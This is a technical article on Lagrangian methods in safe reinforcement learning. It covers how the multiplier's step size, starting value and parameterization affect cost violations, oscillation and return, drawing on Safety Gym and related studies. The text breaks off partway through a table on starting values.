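# Multiplier Step Size, Starting Value and Parameterization in Lagrangian Safe Reinforcement Learning

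## The Lagrangian training loop and the settings it leaves open

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent follows a policy, usually a neural network that turns each situation into probabilities over actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward per episode (the return). Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some harm low, such as collisions or wear on a motor. Lagrangian methods multiply the harm by a weight, the multiplier λ, subtract the result from the reward, and adjust λ during training. The approach is old, simple and very widely used, but programmers still have to decide how λ changes, and methods that share the Lagrangian name differ in this more than readers might expect.

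### The constrained problem and the price on cost

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward at each step. A CMDP adds a cost at each step and a cost limit d. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost per episode, the problem is

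maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The policies that meet the condition form the feasible set. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but most of the experiments below combine them into a single cost.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two reasons to constrain harm rather than subtract a fixed penalty for it from the reward. First, a designer who knows the acceptable level of harm has no way to compute the matching penalty before training. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe agent, and too large a one may give an agent that learns nothing. Second, a penalty that gives an acceptable level of harm at the end of training does not specifically limit harm during training.

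*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) provides good evidence for the first reason. It trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, and tried several fixed penalties. A penalty of 0.1 was far too harsh for the HalfCheetah robot, holding torque to about 14% but cutting reward from roughly 2,990 to just under zero. The same penalty was too lax for the Swimmer and the Humanoid, whose torque was over the limit at 32.8% and 28.5%.

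The Lagrangian replaces the fixed penalty with a variable:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training looks for the policy that makes L large and the λ that makes it small. If a policy costs more than d, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so no infeasible policy can be a solution. If a policy costs less than d, L is smallest at λ = 0 and the penalty vanishes. At the balance point between these cases, the multiplier takes its optimal value λ* and the best policy just meets the limit. If the limit is so loose that the best unconstrained policy already meets it, λ* is zero. Santiago Paternain and co-workers proved in 2019 that, for constrained reinforcement learning in its idealized form, the relaxed problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one.

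The multiplier λ is measured in units of reward per unit of cost. At λ = 0.2, five more units of cost are worth accepting only if they bring more than one unit of return. On a curve of the best achievable return against the cost allowed, a policy trained at a fixed λ should settle where the slope equals λ, because beyond that point extra cost adds too little return. The right λ for a given cost limit is therefore the slope of the curve at that limit, but nobody knows the curve in advance.

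Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) traced these curves in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, with ten random seeds per multiplier, for a total of 250 runs per task, each 35 million steps long. The curves had quite different shapes. In a task where a simple robot circles an area, return fell steeply once the allowed cost dropped below about 20 and hardly changed above it. In a task about pressing buttons, the slope was nearly constant. On a nearly straight curve, a single multiplier suits almost every cost level, so a small error in λ can change the final cost a lot. Even a multiplier picked from the sweep for a particular limit often missed it. In the circling task, with a limit of 25, the average final cost was 4.75, which they attribute to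 smoothing in their estimate of the curve.

So a search for λ* costs hundreds of runs and may still miss. The alternative is to adjust the price from the measured cost. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), and a step that makes L smaller therefore adds a multiple of the constraint gap J_C − d:

λ_new = max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)).

This update is plain dual ascent. The multiplier rises when the agent's cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it, since the cost then needs no further reduction. The step size η sets how much the multiplier changes for each unit of difference between the cost and the limit. The multiplier is clipped at zero because a negative value would reward the agent for incurring cost.

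### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy through many small updates and limits how far each round of updates can shift the action probabilities. *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, lists the function calls in order, and the library's code contains the details.

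Each iteration begins by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps, 20,000 in OmniSafe's example, and recording the state, action, reward and cost at each one. In Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released with their paper, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 20,000 steps make 20 episodes. The cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, so an episode cost of 60 means 60 unsafe steps.

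The program then averages the total cost over the episodes and uses the difference between this average and the limit to update λ. OmniSafe's code does this before updating the policy, so each policy update uses the λ computed from the same batch. The library's guide describes the opposite order, with λ updated after the policy. That order adds a delay of one iteration, because each policy update uses the λ computed from the previous batch.

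Next comes the judgement of each action. Two critics, networks trained to predict the future reward and the future cost from a given state, supply a baseline for each quantity. The reward advantage A_R is how much better than expected an action turned out for reward, and the cost advantage A_C is how much more cost than expected it brought. OmniSafe combines them as

A = (A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ).

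Dividing by 1 + λ limits the size of the policy update when λ is large, though some implementations leave it out. For an action with A_R = 2 and A_C = 3, the combined advantage is about 0.33 at λ = 0.5, so PPO makes the action more likely. At λ = 1 it is −0.5, so PPO makes the same action less likely.

PPO then updates the policy with these combined advantages, going through the batch repeatedly in minibatches, and updates the critics afterward. Spoor and colleagues used 20 update iterations per batch and minibatches of 1,024 steps.

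The cost limit d does not appear in the combined advantage. It enters the Lagrangian only through the term λd, which does not depend on the policy and so drops out of the policy gradient. The limit therefore affects the policy update only through λ. If λ is badly set, the agent in effect trains against the wrong limit until λ adjusts.

The multiplier and the policy are also usually trained on slightly different measures of cost. The multiplier update normally uses the plain sum of costs in an episode, while the critics usually discount future costs. In the runs of Spoor and colleagues the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a collision several hundred steps away counts for almost nothing. Tessler and colleagues openly accepted this mismatch. They called the discounted cost a guiding signal, kept the original constraint for the multiplier, and proved convergence to a feasible policy only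 under an assumption that relates the two.

### One critic or two

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization is the clearest example of an older design. It subtracts the penalty from the reward, giving r − λc, and trains a single critic on the result, which requires very little change to an existing program. It worked reasonably well on the torque task. Three of the six robots finished below the 25% limit, and the other three exceeded it by at most 1.7 percentage points.

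The weakness is that the critic's target changes whenever λ does. Suppose a state has an expected future reward of 10 and an expected future cost of 20. If λ rises from 0.5 to 1, the state's penalized value falls from 0 to −10, even though the state and the policy are the same. The single critic's estimate is now off by 10, and the critic needs more training before its advantage estimates are reliable. Tessler and colleagues addressed this by giving the critic the highest learning rate, the policy a lower one and the multiplier the lowest.

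Separate reward and cost critics avoid this problem because neither prediction depends on λ, and the program applies the current λ afterwards. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for this reason, since its multiplier can change quickly. Some of the large multiplier steps that people now use would be hard to sustain with one critic.

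### How to score a run

The obvious measures are final return and final cost, usually averaged over the last stretch of training. Spoor and colleagues averaged over the last 5%. Ray and colleagues added the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of environment steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a run whose average episode just meets the limit has a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that met the limit at the end of training above every agent that broke it, then compared those that met it on return and cost rate.

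They acknowledged two weaknesses of the cost rate. Averaging over a long run can hide high costs early in training. A run that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 also gets the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, though few people would call them equally safe.

Stooke and colleagues distinguished these two cases by summing, over all iterations of a run, the amount by which the average episode cost exceeded the limit, counting zero when it did not. The steady run scores 0, and the swinging run scores 25 for every bad iteration. The sum grows with the number of iterations, so it can only compare runs of the same length and batch size. It also ignores any cost below the limit, which Ray and colleagues had argued against because, in their view, equal total costs usually mean equal risk.

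The measures can give very different results. A run of 500 iterations might have an episode cost of 60 for the first 200 and 20 for the other 300, with a limit of 25. The final cost of 20 is within the limit, but the cost rate is 0.036, 44% above what the limit allows, and the summed violation is 200 × 35 = 7,000. Lagrangian training produces this pattern naturally. If λ starts low, only measured violation raises it, so the agent has to break the limit for a while before λ is high enough to stop it. The convergence proofs don't rule this out, because they concern where training ends up and assume a multiplier that changes slowly compared with the policy.

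A table that reports only final cost omits all of this. Some newer work reports more. For example, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, a 2026 paper on a different multiplier controller, tabulates the violation rate, the size of the violations and the average cost during training.

### Why PPO-Lagrangian became the baseline

The method owes much of its reputation to the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark. The suite has 18 constrained environments, which combine three robots (a simple point, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") with three tasks and two hazard densities. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 and ran three random seeds in every environment. They tested PPO, TRPO (an older, related algorithm that limits each policy step more strictly) and Lagrangian versions of both. The main competing method was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which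 computes a new penalty at every update to keep each new policy within the cost limit.

The scores below are averages over all 18 environments. Unconstrained PPO is not listed, but it scores 1.0 on every measure by definition. Violation is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the limit, divided by the same amount for unconstrained PPO.

| Algorithm | Violation | Return | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
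| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.004 |

CPO kept over three quarters of the return but removed only about 40% of the violation. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the violation but gave up most of the return. They ranked higher because a broken limit outweighed everything else in the comparison. This contradicted the earlier paper that introduced CPO, and Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors that hurt CPO on harder tasks. The result is easier to believe because Joshua Achiam was the lead author of that earlier paper. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) wrote that Safety Gym had exposed the limits of CPO and turned his work towards Lagrangian methods.

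The averages still call for some caution. PPO-Lagrangian's 0.24 combines 0.348 on the point robot and 0.373 on the car with 0.0 on Doggo, where the agent stayed safe by achieving essentially nothing. Three seeds is also few for a method this variable. Even with ten seeds, Spoor and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 10 on an average return of 42 for the dual-ascent multiplier in the circling task. Ray and colleagues had tuned the settings by hand, separately for each class of algorithm, and cautioned readers not to take the scores as the best each class could do. The gap in violation between PPO-Lagrangian and CPO is probably too wide for tuning to close, but the benchmark cannot show how much of the missing return is due to the tasks and how much to poor settings for λ.

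Later comparisons mostly gave similar results. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, rated Lagrangian methods the most effective for safety overall, though they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. It found that CPO-type methods kept reward high but compromised safety. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, called the Lagrangian approach dependable but limited. Convenience also helped, since a programmer with a working PPO needs to add only a cost critic and a few lines of code. Stooke and colleagues called the method a "workhorse baseline" in 2020, and researchers still compare new algorithms against it, as in *CSPO* (June 2026).

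### A running example and four choices

In the running example, the cost limit is 25 and the agent's measured cost is 60 per episode, so the constraint gap is 35. The multiplier changes every 20,000 environment steps, or 500 times in a run of 10 million steps. The measured cost is invented, but the other settings follow common practice. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another open-source library, also uses a limit of 25 and one update per batch of data. In the current batch, the agent took 1,200 unsafe steps where the limit allows 500, so plain dual ascent adds 35η to λ.

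Whether adding 35η to λ is a small or large change depends on η and on the previous value of λ. OmniSafe's guide warns that users often have to set η and the starting value of λ by hand, and that large values risk low reward while small ones risk violations. *CSPO* reports the same sensitivity in PPO-Lagrangian. Published set-ups differ widely. SafePO starts λ at 0.001 and Spoor and colleagues started it at 1.0, both with a nominal step size of 0.035.

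The loop leaves four settings open. The first two are the step size η and the starting value λ0. The third is how the program stores and optimizes the multiplier. It can store the multiplier as a clipped number or through a softplus or exponential function, and optimize it with plain gradient steps or Adam. The fourth is whether the program divides the policy objective by 1 + λ.

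## The size of the multiplier step

In the running example, with a cost of 60 per episode and a limit of 25, a step size η of 0.035 raises λ by 0.035 × 35 = 1.225 in one update. An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3 has a negative combined advantage once λ exceeds 2/3, so a single update from zero is enough to make PPO discourage an action it had been encouraging. λ can fall by at most 0.875 per update, because episode cost cannot go below zero and so the constraint gap cannot go below −25. It can rise much faster, since an agent that is unsafe on all 1,000 steps of every episode would raise λ by about 34 in one update.

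### A running total of past violations

Under plain dual ascent, λ depends on the whole history of the run. Each update adds to a number that already contains all the earlier updates, so after k of them

λ_k = λ_0 + η × (sum of all constraint gaps so far),

as long as clipping at zero has not interfered. Stooke and colleagues pointed out that control engineers have a name for this rule, integral control, because the controller responds to the accumulated error. A heater run this way would set its power by the total degree-hours of cold since the morning, and it would still be at full power when the room reached the right temperature.

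The formula also determines how much constraint violation a run must go through. If λ starts at zero and needs to reach an optimal value λ* of 1, the constraint gaps must add up to 1/η, whatever the policy does in the meantime. At η = 0.035 that is about 29 units of cost, less than the gap of 35 in one batch of the running example. At η = 0.001 it is 1,000 units, or 29 batches at that gap. At η = 0.0001 it is 10,000 units, or 286 batches, more than half of the 500 in the run. For a given η, only a higher starting value reduces this total. Batches below the limit subtract from the total, so a run that swings back and forth across the limit can accumulate far more violation.

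Once λ has grown large, it takes a long time to come down. Ten batches at a cost of 60 with η = 0.035 bring λ to 12.25. If the agent then settles at a cost of 20, λ falls by only 0.175 per batch and needs 70 batches to return to zero, and for most of that time the penalty is much heavier than the limit requires. Control engineers call this windup. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes the same problem for tight limits and unsafe initial policies, and replaces the plain sum with a weighted average so that older gaps count for less. However, when the gap stays at zero, the average decays to zero as well, and the penalty disappears with it. If the task needs a positive λ*, the cost therefore has to settle somewhat above the limit. A plain sum can stay at any positive value while the gap is zero, which is why Stooke and colleagues kept an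 integral term in their controller.

### Why cost and multiplier swing

Windup suggests that the cost will overshoot. A short derivation shows when it will also oscillate. Write x for the policy's parameters and treat training as continuous, so that both the policy and the multiplier follow their gradients:

dx/dt = ∇J_R − λ ∇J_C

dλ/dt = η (J_C − d)

Now differentiate the first equation with respect to time. The gradients ∇J_R and ∇J_C change as x moves, at a rate given by their matrices of second derivatives, H_R and H_C, multiplied by the velocity dx/dt. Because λ changes too, the product rule yields one more term, (dλ/dt) ∇J_C, and the second equation says what dλ/dt is. Substituting and collecting terms gives

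d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + η (J_C − d) ∇J_C = 0, where A = λ H_C − H_R.

John Platt and Alan Barr derived this equation for constrained neural systems in 1988, and Stooke and colleagues brought it to safe reinforcement learning. It has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring with friction. The last term acts as the spring, pulling the policy back towards the limit more strongly the further the cost is from it, and η is the spring's stiffness. The matrix A acts as the friction. Platt and Barr proved that the system converges to a solution that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, which roughly means that friction opposes motion in every direction. They also noted that the system tends to oscillate before settling, with a frequency and a settling time that depend on η. Nobody can check the condition on A for a deep network during training, and the friction changes as training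 proceeds because A depends on λ.

With a single parameter and constant friction the equation can be solved by hand. Let a be the friction and b the slope of the cost, so that the gap equals bx. Then

d²x/dt² + a dx/dt + η b² x = 0,

and the solution oscillates whenever η b² is greater than a²/4. Below that value the cost creeps back to the limit without swinging. Above it, the swings die out at the rate a/2 whatever η is, and a stiffer spring makes them quicker. It also makes them smaller in the case that matters most. Suppose reward learning drives the cost up through the limit while λ is still zero. With light friction, the highest point it reaches afterwards is roughly proportional to 1/√η, and so is the length of each swing. A step size 100 times larger gives swings about 10 times shorter and 10 times smaller.

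The lag between the two curves follows from dλ/dt = η (J_C − d). λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit and stops only when the cost comes back down to it, so λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. The penalty is therefore heaviest just as the agent becomes compliant, which pushes the cost well below the limit and wastes reward. Then λ falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, where the penalty is lightest and the next violation begins. Stooke and colleagues show such a run on DoggoButton1, where a four-legged robot has to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Cost and multiplier oscillate throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

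### The condition in the convergence proofs

The proofs that Lagrangian training converges avoid the oscillation by assuming three learning speeds, with the critics fastest, the policy slower and the multiplier slowest, as Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) explain in their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. All three step sizes must shrink during training. Each sequence of step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the learner can still cover any distance, but the squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must also go to zero.

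The last requirement matters most. If λ hardly moves while the policy trains, the policy has time to become the best one for that λ, and the critics have time to become accurate. The measured gap then reflects the effect of the current λ, and small corrections take λ to λ*. In the spring picture, η is too small relative to the friction for the system to oscillate.

This safety margin leads to more violations, because the gaps must still add up to λ*/η, which is large now that η is tiny. Stooke and colleagues also concluded from the proofs that the agent may go through many violating iterations before the penalty takes full effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes constraint violations in PPO-Lagrangian and related methods to a multiplier that reacts too slowly.

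It is hard to tell whether a given program meets the condition. Two constant learning rates never strictly meet it, however far apart they are, because their ratio does not go to zero. Comparing the two numbers is not informative, because the policy's learning rate scales changes in network weights and η converts units of cost into units of λ. The number of policy steps between multiplier updates also matters. Stooke and colleagues made 8 gradient steps on the policy per multiplier update, and the settings of Spoor and colleagues, applied to a batch of 20,000 steps, give about 390. With 390 steps, the policy gets much closer to its best response before λ moves again, even if every learning rate is the same.

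At least one reported run did not meet the condition and still worked. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a replication of Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, the single-critic method of Tessler and colleagues. The bloggers built it into a standard PPO implementation and trained the HalfCheetah robot for a million steps under the original torque limit. The original paper's penalties were too weak in the replication. Even λ = 1, ten times the value that had wiped out the original robot's reward, left a reward of about 1,500 and torque at 39%. The bloggers raised λ's learning rate above the policy's so that λ could grow fast enough, and they did not give the critic its own learning rate. The robot learned to walk forward within the limit, and they judged the results comparable to the original.

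The bloggers suspect that the penalty acted more slowly and weakly than in the original paper because PPO's clipping limits how far each round of updates can change the policy. Clipping may also have kept a fast-moving multiplier from doing much harm, but they did not test that. The replication is weak evidence because it covers only one robot on one task, and even the agents without a constraint performed poorly, which the bloggers attribute to small networks. An unstable multiplier therefore could not have reduced performance much. The printed code also has a variable named constraint_lambda where the update formula has the torque limit. The name may only be careless, but if the variable does hold λ, the program was not enforcing the limit that the post describes.

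### The sweep of step sizes in Safety Gym

The best evidence on η is a sweep by Stooke and colleagues in four Safety Gym environments: PointGoal1 (cost limit 25), CarButton1 (50), DoggoGoal2 (50) and DoggoButton1 (200). They varied the step size, which they write K_I, from about 0.0001 to beyond 0.1, with four runs per setting. Each run started from a randomly initialized agent with λ at zero, and λ changed once per iteration of 13,312 environment steps.

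The cost results match the spring equation. With small steps, the cost rose far above the limit and swung slowly around it. As K_I grew, the swings became shorter and smaller, and they disappeared at the top of the range. Total violation over the run also fell, but so did return once K_I was large.

On DoggoButton1, training for 40 million steps with K_I = 0.001 left the cost oscillating, while K_I = 0.1 removed the oscillation but ended with a lower return. Over the first 500 iterations, the larger step made the cost weight, λ/(1 + λ), jump back and forth between its extremes. When this weight is near 1, the policy update is almost entirely about reducing cost and the agent learns almost nothing about pressing buttons, and when it is near 0, the update ignores cost. The average weight over many iterations may be about right, but few individual updates balance return and cost sensibly.

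Simple arithmetic helps explain the jumps. With a limit of 200, a batch can easily miss the limit by 100, which at K_I = 0.1 changes λ by 10 in one update. The settings also list a cost scaling of 1/10. If the multiplier update uses the scaled cost, λ changes by 1, still enough to raise the cost weight from 0 to one half. At K_I = 0.001, the same gap changes λ by 0.1, or by 0.01 with the scaled cost.

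Noise also causes problems, because the program estimates the episode cost from only a handful of episodes. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, the mean of 20 episodes has a standard deviation of about 6.7. At η = 0.035 this noise alone typically moves λ by 0.23 per update, even if the policy doesn't change. At η = 0.001 it moves λ by 0.007. A small step averages the noise over many batches, so less of it reaches the policy than with a large step.

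The sweep used only four runs per setting, but the pattern held in all four environments, and a later study of a quite different algorithm found the same trade-off between safety and return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) trained agents from camera images with an off-policy method, which reuses old experience from a buffer. On DoggoGoal1, the default multiplier rate of 0.000002 gave a much higher return than the competing methods and a cost slightly over the limit. Tripling the rate made the agent markedly safer and cut its return, and the paper concluded that the procedure is sensitive to this rate. The study tested only two rates, with three seeds on a single environment, so it is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the sweep.

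### What a proportional term adds

A small η reacts too late and a large one is too jumpy, so Stooke and colleagues gave the multiplier a second part that depends only on the current gap:

λ = max(0, K_P × (current gap) + K_I × (running total of gaps)).

Setting K_P to zero recovers the usual method. The proportional part responds in the same iteration as the violation and shrinks as the cost returns to the limit, so it does not leave the penalty at its heaviest just as the violation ends. In the second-order equation it adds to the friction and leaves the spring unchanged. In the one-parameter case the friction becomes a + K_P b², and η can be much larger before the system starts to oscillate.

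In experiments on DoggoGoal2 with K_P at 0.25 or 1, most cost oscillations fell to the level of the noise for every K_I above 0.0001. Return stayed fairly high for K_I up to 0.1, which gives a usable range of about three orders of magnitude. In DoggoButton1, K_P = 1 with K_I = 0.01 damped the oscillations at each of four cost limits from 50 to 200. At K_I = 0.001, the proportional term kept the cost weight fairly steady, so the agent could keep learning about reward in every iteration. Across the four environments, the proportional term reduced the summed violation for every K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term acted so fast that the proportional term made little difference. A third term, which responds to increases in cost from one iteration to the next, removed the remaining overshoot.

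*Saute RL* (2022) compared the three-term controller with a plain Lagrangian version of TRPO and found no significant difference after considerable tuning. In its car navigation task, with K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.1, both methods scored 2.91. The mean cost was 13.7 with the controller and 16.7 without it, but cost in the worst one per cent of episodes was higher with the controller (83 against 64). The comparison is weak because the unconstrained agent had a mean cost of about 20, so neither Lagrangian method was cutting cost by much, and a better multiplier rule had little room to improve the result.

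*Safety-Gymnasium* reports that the three-term controller had fewer strongly unsafe episodes in training than PPO-Lagrangian, at similar reward. But in its table of final results for the 20 navigation tasks at the first difficulty level, PPO-Lagrangian ends above the cost limit in 6 tasks and the three-term controller in 11. In CarGoal1, the controller's final cost is about two and a half times the limit, and its reward is 3% of that of unconstrained PPO. Some of these numbers look like the result of failed runs or poorly chosen gains, and a controller with three gains can be mistuned in more ways than a rule with one. The sweep by Stooke and colleagues supports the claim that a proportional term makes K_I easier to choose, but they proposed the term themselves and tuned the other gains by hand. In 2026, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* still lists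 the need for environment-specific retuning as a fault of the three-term controller.

### Does a high rate cause oscillation or cure it?

The sweep seems to contradict common advice. *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that a high multiplier rate causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows convergence, while Stooke and colleagues saw the oscillations vanish as the rate increased. The OmniSafe guide is sometimes grouped with *Safety-Gymnasium*, but it makes a different claim. It lists overshoot as a general weakness of Lagrangian methods and warns that a high rate risks low reward and a low rate risks violations, which matches the sweep's results.

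Much of the remaining disagreement is about which curve oscillates. In the sweep, a high multiplier learning rate steadied the episode cost but made λ jump, so whether it seems to cause or cure oscillation depends on which of the two is plotted. Most of the published curves are smoothed, which could hide fast swings in cost, but the summed violation counts every iteration separately and it also improved.

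The range also matters because the spring equation assumes continuous time, while real programs update λ once per batch. A small calculation with invented coefficients shows the difference. In this example, λ* is 1. In each batch, λ first moves by η times the gap. The gap then shrinks by 5%, which acts as friction, and falls by 5 units of cost for each unit λ is above λ*, or rises at the same rate if λ is below it. The run starts with cost at the limit and λ at zero.

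| Step size η | Length of one swing | Highest cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94 batches | 45 |
| 0.035 | 15 batches | 11 |
| 0.1 | 9 batches | 7 |
| 0.8 | flips every batch | grows until clipping stops it |

Up to a point, a higher multiplier learning rate makes the swings shorter and smaller, as in the sweep. Above about 0.78, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix, and the loop becomes unstable. This threshold depends on how strongly the policy reacts to λ within one batch. A policy that takes 390 gradient steps between multiplier updates probably reacts more than one that takes 8, so it should become unstable at a lower rate.

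The cause of an oscillation can therefore be diagnosed from how λ moves. If the cost swings over many batches and λ follows a quarter of a cycle behind, λ is reacting too late, and a larger η or a proportional term should help. If λ jumps up and down from one batch to the next, η is too large or the cost estimate is too noisy. Lowering η in the first case would make the violations longer and larger, at least until η is small enough to stop the oscillation, and by then the main problem is that λ climbs too slowly.

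Off-policy methods seem more prone to instability. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared several safe methods on six tasks, then varied the multiplier's learning rate for two of the methods. They tested an off-policy Lagrangian method with a single λ on a speed-limit task, and Feasible Actor-Critic, which trains a network to output a separate multiplier for each state, in a driving simulator. For both methods, swings in λ visibly disturbed the learning curves, and raising the rate could degrade performance dramatically. The effect was worst for the multiplier network. They advise keeping the multiplier's rate far below the policy's, and in their main comparison they used 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy. They also updated the multiplier network every 12 steps and the policy every 2.

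Their results suggest that this caution has a drawback. At the recommended slow rate, the single-multiplier method still ended with 27% unsafe steps on the speed-limit task, where the aim was essentially none, and results varied widely across the five seeds. Feasible Actor-Critic got down to 1% at the same nominal rate. The two methods differ in other ways, so the slow rate may not be the cause, but λ started at zero and had to climb by very small increments.

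### Why step sizes do not carry over between programs

Published values of the multiplier step size η differ by several orders of magnitude, mostly because η multiplies different quantities at different frequencies. The rate of 0.00001 from Zhang and colleagues is 3,500 times smaller than 0.035, and the default of Hogewind and colleagues is smaller still.

The agent in the running example takes 60 unsafe steps, spread evenly over each episode of 1,000 steps, against a limit of 25. Over 20,000 environment steps, on-policy programs such as PPO-Lagrangian usually update λ once, using the measured cost per episode. The off-policy method in the toolkit of Zhang and colleagues uses the cost critic's estimate of discounted future cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rate of 0.06 unsafe steps per step adds up to 6, the limit becomes 2.5, and the gap between them is 3.5. If λ is updated after every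 environment step, there are 20,000 small updates. The pseudocode of Hogewind and colleagues also updates λ at every environment step, but with the undiscounted cost of real episodes. The replication of ICLR Blogposts averaged cost over time steps, which makes the gap 0.035.

| What the update uses | η | Gap | Updates in 20,000 steps | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured episode cost, once per batch | 0.035 | 35 | 1 | 1.2 |
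| Measured cost per time step, once per batch | 0.035 | 0.035 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Critic's discounted estimate, every step (Zhang and colleagues' rate) | 0.00001 | 3.5 | 20,000 | 0.7 |
| Measured episode cost, every step (Hogewind and colleagues' rate) | 0.000002 | 35 | 20,000 | 1.4 |

The three rates that look most different move λ at nearly the same speed, while the two identical rates move it at speeds that differ by a factor of 1,000. The calculation holds the gap fixed, which a real policy would not do. It also ignores that the toolkit updates its policy only on every second step, which would halve the change in λ if λ follows the same schedule. Neither simplification affects the comparison much. The figure of 0.035 also needs caution because many libraries pass the gap to Adam, an optimizer that rescales it, so η no longer multiplies the gap directly.

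Using a critic's cost estimate instead of a measured cost can introduce bias as well as change the scale. An integral controller drives the gap between the cost it receives and the limit to zero. If the critic underestimates costs by a fixed amount, λ settles where the estimated cost equals the limit, the true cost stays above the limit by that amount, and no choice of η can correct this. Hogewind and colleagues first tried the critic's estimate, but found that in their partially observed environments the bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, so they switched to measured episode costs. Measured costs are noisier and arrive only at the end of an episode, which is part of why the rate has to be so small when λ is updated at every step.

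The scale of the reward matters in a similar way. If every reward in a task becomes 10 times larger, the best policy stays the same but λ* becomes 10 times larger, and η must grow by the same factor to give the same training. Stooke and colleagues confirmed this on PointGoal1, where runs with K_I = 0.1 and tenfold rewards behaved like runs with K_I = 0.01 and ordinary rewards, and like runs with K_I = 0.001 and rewards cut to a tenth. Rescaling the cost has a stronger effect. If the program divides every cost by 10, λ* becomes 10 times larger and each gap becomes 10 times smaller, so η must be 100 times larger. The scaling of 1/10 in the sweep could therefore mean that its K_I of 0.1 corresponds to an η of 0.001 on raw costs, which would make the top of that range quite small compared with other programs. Some implementations also standardize the reward and cost advantages before combining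 them, as OmniSafe allows, and then λ weighs standardized quantities whose scale shifts during training.

To remove the effect of units, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size, so that λ = 1 always gives the two equal influence. With this correction and a single setting of the gains, training on PointGoal1 was nearly identical across reward scales from 0.1 to 10. A variant based on how far each objective would shift the policy's action probabilities also worked, though not as well.

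Another remedy is to set the step from the range that λ should cover. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that adapt from one episode to the next after training. It sweeps fixed multipliers to find the largest useful λ for each environment, which ranges from 1 to 30, and uses that value as the step size, with costs divided by the largest cost budget in the range. In PointGoal, where the largest λ is 30 and the largest budget is 50, the step is 0.6 per unit of cost. That would be very large for PPO-Lagrangian, but here the multiplier's average peak was between a quarter and a half of its allowed range. It peaked within three episodes in most of the environments and then declined slowly.

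## The starting value and the upper limit of the multiplier

The running total of constraint gaps takes time to build up, so the starting value λ0 alone determines how heavily the agent is penalized for cost in the first batches. Stooke and colleagues started at 0 and Spoor and colleagues at 1.0. *Safety-Gymnasium* lists a starting value of 0.00001 for SafePO's multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian.

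### Starting near zero

At λ = 0.001, a unit of cost counts for a thousandth of a unit of reward, so PPO trains the agent almost as if the constraint did not exist. The agent learns unsafe shortcuts along with the task and keeps exceeding the cost limit until λ has grown enough for the penalty to outweigh the extra reward from those shortcuts.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports this sequence outside robotics. The agent must make a plant's output follow demand while keeping the inlet and outlet temperatures within limits. Early in training, it followed demand closely but violated the temperature constraints. As the multipliers grew, it began to satisfy the constraints and followed demand only when that was feasible.

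If the gap stays constant, the number of updates before λ reaches its optimal value is

catch-up time = (λ* − λ0) / (η × gap).

The table applies this to the running example's gap of 35 and a λ* of 4.33, the value Spoor and colleagues found for a button-pressing task. It assumes plain gradient steps on λ itself, since Adam, softplus and log-space multipliers change the calculation.

| Step size η | Batches to reach λ* from λ0 = 0 | Batches to reach λ* from λ0 = 1 |
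|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
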